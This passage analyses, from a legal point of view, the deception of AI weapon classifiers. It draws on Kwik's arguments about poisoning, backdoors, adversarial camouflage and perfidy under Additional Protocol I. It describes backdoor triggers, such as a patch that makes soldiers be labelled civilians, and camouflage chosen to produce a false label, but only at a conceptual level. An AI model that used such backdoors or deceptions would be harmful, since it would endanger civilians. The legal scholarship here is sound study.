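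Legal experts disagree about when someone who causes a weapon to strike indiscriminately is responsible as an attacker. Under the *Oslo Manual* of 2020, an expert restatement of the law, a hacker is responsible if he intends such a strike, but not if he only foresees it. Kwik would hold him responsible in both cases when the deception exploits a classifier. He reasons that the weapon's owner often cannot see an adversarial pattern, so unless the deceiver had to protect civilians, nobody would be protecting them. This is convincing, but neither his article nor the manual binds any state. According to the Völkerrechtsblog page *Jonathan Kwik*, he is helping to draft a manual on the law of AI in warfare, a project due to run until 2027.

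Someone who poisons training data may not know when or where the enemy will use the finished weapon, and Kwik thinks this makes poisoning less likely to count as an attack. A backdoor is more likely to count, because the person who shows the trigger chooses the moment and can see who is nearby.

### Perfidy when only a machine is deceived

Perfidy is an exception to the freedom to deceive. Under Additional Protocol I, soldiers may not kill, injure or capture an enemy by leading him to believe that the law protects them and then betraying that trust. The usual example is pretending to be a civilian or a Red Cross worker to get close enough to shoot.

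IARPA's imagined backdoor, which makes a classifier label soldiers with a certain patch as civilians, comes very close to this. Kwik nevertheless doubts that it would be perfidy if the weapon had no human operator. He prefers to read the treaty as protecting human trust, since a machine only executes its program. The case for perfidy would be stronger if an operator saw the label "civilian" and cancelled a strike. He leaves the question open in his follow-up article.

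One practical objection to his preferred reading is that armies will program weapons to spare Red Cross workers only if the label is usually correct. If enemies are allowed to make machines apply it to soldiers, armies have less reason to trust it, and real Red Cross workers will be in greater danger. The ban on perfidy exists to prevent the same harm when people are deceived.

Intent may matter as well. The Chinese car camouflage lowers the detector's confidence that a car is present, but it isn't designed to produce any particular label instead. If a drone reported a camouflaged army truck as a bus, the soldiers inside would be wrongly protected, but nobody would have planned it. Kwik points out that the deceiving side often cannot observe the label. An army that tested several textures on a captured drone and picked the one that produced "bus" would find it harder to deny that it meant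 to pose as civilians.

Kwik also considers an attack that makes a weapon falsely detect dozens of civilians on the roof of a military building, so that it cancels its strike. Using real civilians this way is illegal human shielding. He is inclined to think that faking them is lawful because nobody is in danger, though he accepts that lawyers could argue either way.

### What the weapon's owner must do

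An army remains responsible for its own weapons even when the enemy breaks the law. It must monitor them, intervene if they begin to endanger civilians and try to make them resistant to deception. Kwik writes that an army that released badly poisoned systems could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack. Armies therefore have a legal as well as a military reason to test models for backdoors and adversarial weaknesses before using them.

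Owners of weapons that use classifiers also have a reason to keep good records, because after an incident they may be the only ones able to examine the model's inputs. Investigators have to infer the enemy's intention from the method of attack. If a backdoor made a gun fire at a particular group of people, someone probably chose that group. A general loss of accuracy reveals much less about what the enemy wanted.

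Kwik limits the owner's duty to deceptions that the owner can foresee and identify, so publishing an attack gives it a legal importance that the researchers may not have intended. An army can plausibly say that it did not foresee a secret method, but this is harder to claim about a camouflage pattern that researchers have described at a major conference, tested on several detectors and released publicly.
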